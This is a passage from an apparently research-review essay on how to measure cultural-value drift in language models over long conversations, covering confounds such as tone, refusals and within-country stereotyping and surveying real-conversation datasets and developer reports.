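Tone is harder to control for. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote their prompts in a neutral, a friendly and a combative style. Changing the style moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units on the values map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o's default and Jordan. On average, both the friendly and the combative prompts moved models toward self-expression and secular values, which is also the direction of the feared drift. These tests set the tone in the system prompt, but conversations develop a tone too. If a chat about the daughter's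 job becomes friendly by turn 20, the model's advice to her father might become more Western because of the friendliness rather than the number of turns. Comparing friendly and businesslike users over the same number of turns would separate the two explanations.

Refusals create another false signal. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under every prompt. A model that answered them at turn 1 and refused at turn 20 could seem to have changed its values when only the set of answered questions had changed. Comparisons should use only questions the model answered both times. They should also cover several subjects, because *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that a model's match with a culture on one set of issues did not predict its match on others.

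### Stereotypes that pass as fidelity

High scores at turn 1 may come from exaggerating cultural differences. If the average gap between real people in the five countries is 0.3 and a model starts at 0.4, narrowing to 0.3 would make its advice more accurate. Only a fall below 0.3 would make it less accurate.

*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) divides the divergence between simulated countries by the divergence between the real ones. A ratio above 1 means the simulation exaggerates the differences, and a ratio below 1 means it understates them. For example, if the real divergence is 0.3, a simulated divergence of 0.4 gives a ratio of 1.33, and a fall to 0.2 gives 0.67. Both errors are common. Across 36 combinations of country and model, one method of simulating respondents exaggerated the differences in 33, and another understated them in 33. A study of drift should report this ratio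 at every checkpoint, because the same fall in divergence can make one model more accurate and another less so.

A model can also stereotype people within a country. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that most evaluations compare a model's average with a population's average, so a model can do well by giving everyone in a country the same typical values. A lawyer in Jakarta and a farmer in rural Java might get different advice early in a conversation, but later both get the advice suited to an average Indonesian. None of the measures so far would detect this loss of variation, because the country's average has not changed.

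Each culture in the test therefore needs several families who differ in religion, income and region, and the researchers also need to measure the gaps between these families. A model is unlikely to show the full human range even at turn 1. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), most models' simulated people clustered more tightly than real people, and simulating 1,100 people instead of 50 did not fix the problem.

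### Evidence from real conversations

Using records of real conversations would avoid the need for simulated users, but as of early December 2026, no published study appears to have followed a model's cultural values turn by turn in real conversations from several countries. Several studies have some of what such a study would need.

Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, come closest in design. They used 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, and compared how often each side used words from 112 categories, such as words about emotion or obligation. If the user's share of words in a category at turn $t$ is $U_t$ and the model's is $C_t$, their similarity is

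$$1-\frac{|U_t-C_t|}{U_t+C_t+0.0001}$$

If 4% of a father's words express obligation and 2% of the model's do, the similarity is about 0.67. Chang and Wang conclude that the two sides' styles converge as a conversation goes on. They base this on 98 categories whose trend differed significantly from the overall average. In 58 of them, similarity rose faster than that average. But some categories will always be above an average and others below it, so this count is weak evidence that similarity rose overall.

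Their result on culture is more relevant. A user's earlier word use helped predict the model's later word use in 72% of categories for users from the most individualist countries, and in 64% for users from the most collectivist ones. Models may therefore adapt somewhat less to users from collectivist countries, who are the focus of the concern about drift. However, this result is about vocabulary, and a model can repeat a user's words about family duty while advising against that duty. The conversations were also short, averaging 3.4 turns.

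WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, includes some longer ones. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) examined morality and politeness in 15,881 WildChat conversations that average about 30 messages, or 15 turns, but it compared them with conversations between people, not across countries. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, including their turn-taking, but did not test for cultural drift. Country information is not always available, so *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) had to sample WildChat by language, which is a poor substitute when Nigerians and Australians both write in English.

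The most promising data come from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people expressed themselves, rather than seeking information or delegating a task, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. They did not score ChatGPT's values by turn, but their data could support such a study.

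Measuring the effect would require comparing early and late replies within the same long conversations. Comparing turn 2 of all conversations with turn 20 of the few that last that long would mix drift with the reasons people keep talking. Users who dislike the advice may leave, so even the long conversations would underrepresent them. The users' messages need scores too, because *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports a shift in people's values within ten minutes of conversation. If a father and the model advising him both place more weight on personal choice by turn 20, it matters which of them changed first.

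Developers have far more data. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users had asked for something subjective. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, even after adjustments for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. So some differences between languages do persist in real use.

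These differences are weak evidence about individualism or family duty, because the four scales in the analysis compare styles of assistance, such as warmth versus rigour and depth versus brevity. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that the scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after those adjustments, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 translated conversations but could not rule it out.

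The labels also apply to whole conversations, so a conversation in which Claude considers the parents only in its first reply gets the same mark for that value as one in which it considers them throughout. The researchers did not separate countries that share a language, either.

Developers' reports on new models do not appear to fill this gap. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 and its report on Claude Mythos 5.1 both describe multi-turn tests of harmful requests, and the Opus 5 report also describes multi-turn tests of election integrity. Neither appears to test cultural values by turn. Anthropic does suggest profiling a model's values before and after release. Labelling the first and last few replies of each conversation separately would turn that profile into a first test of whether differences between languages narrow as a conversation goes on.
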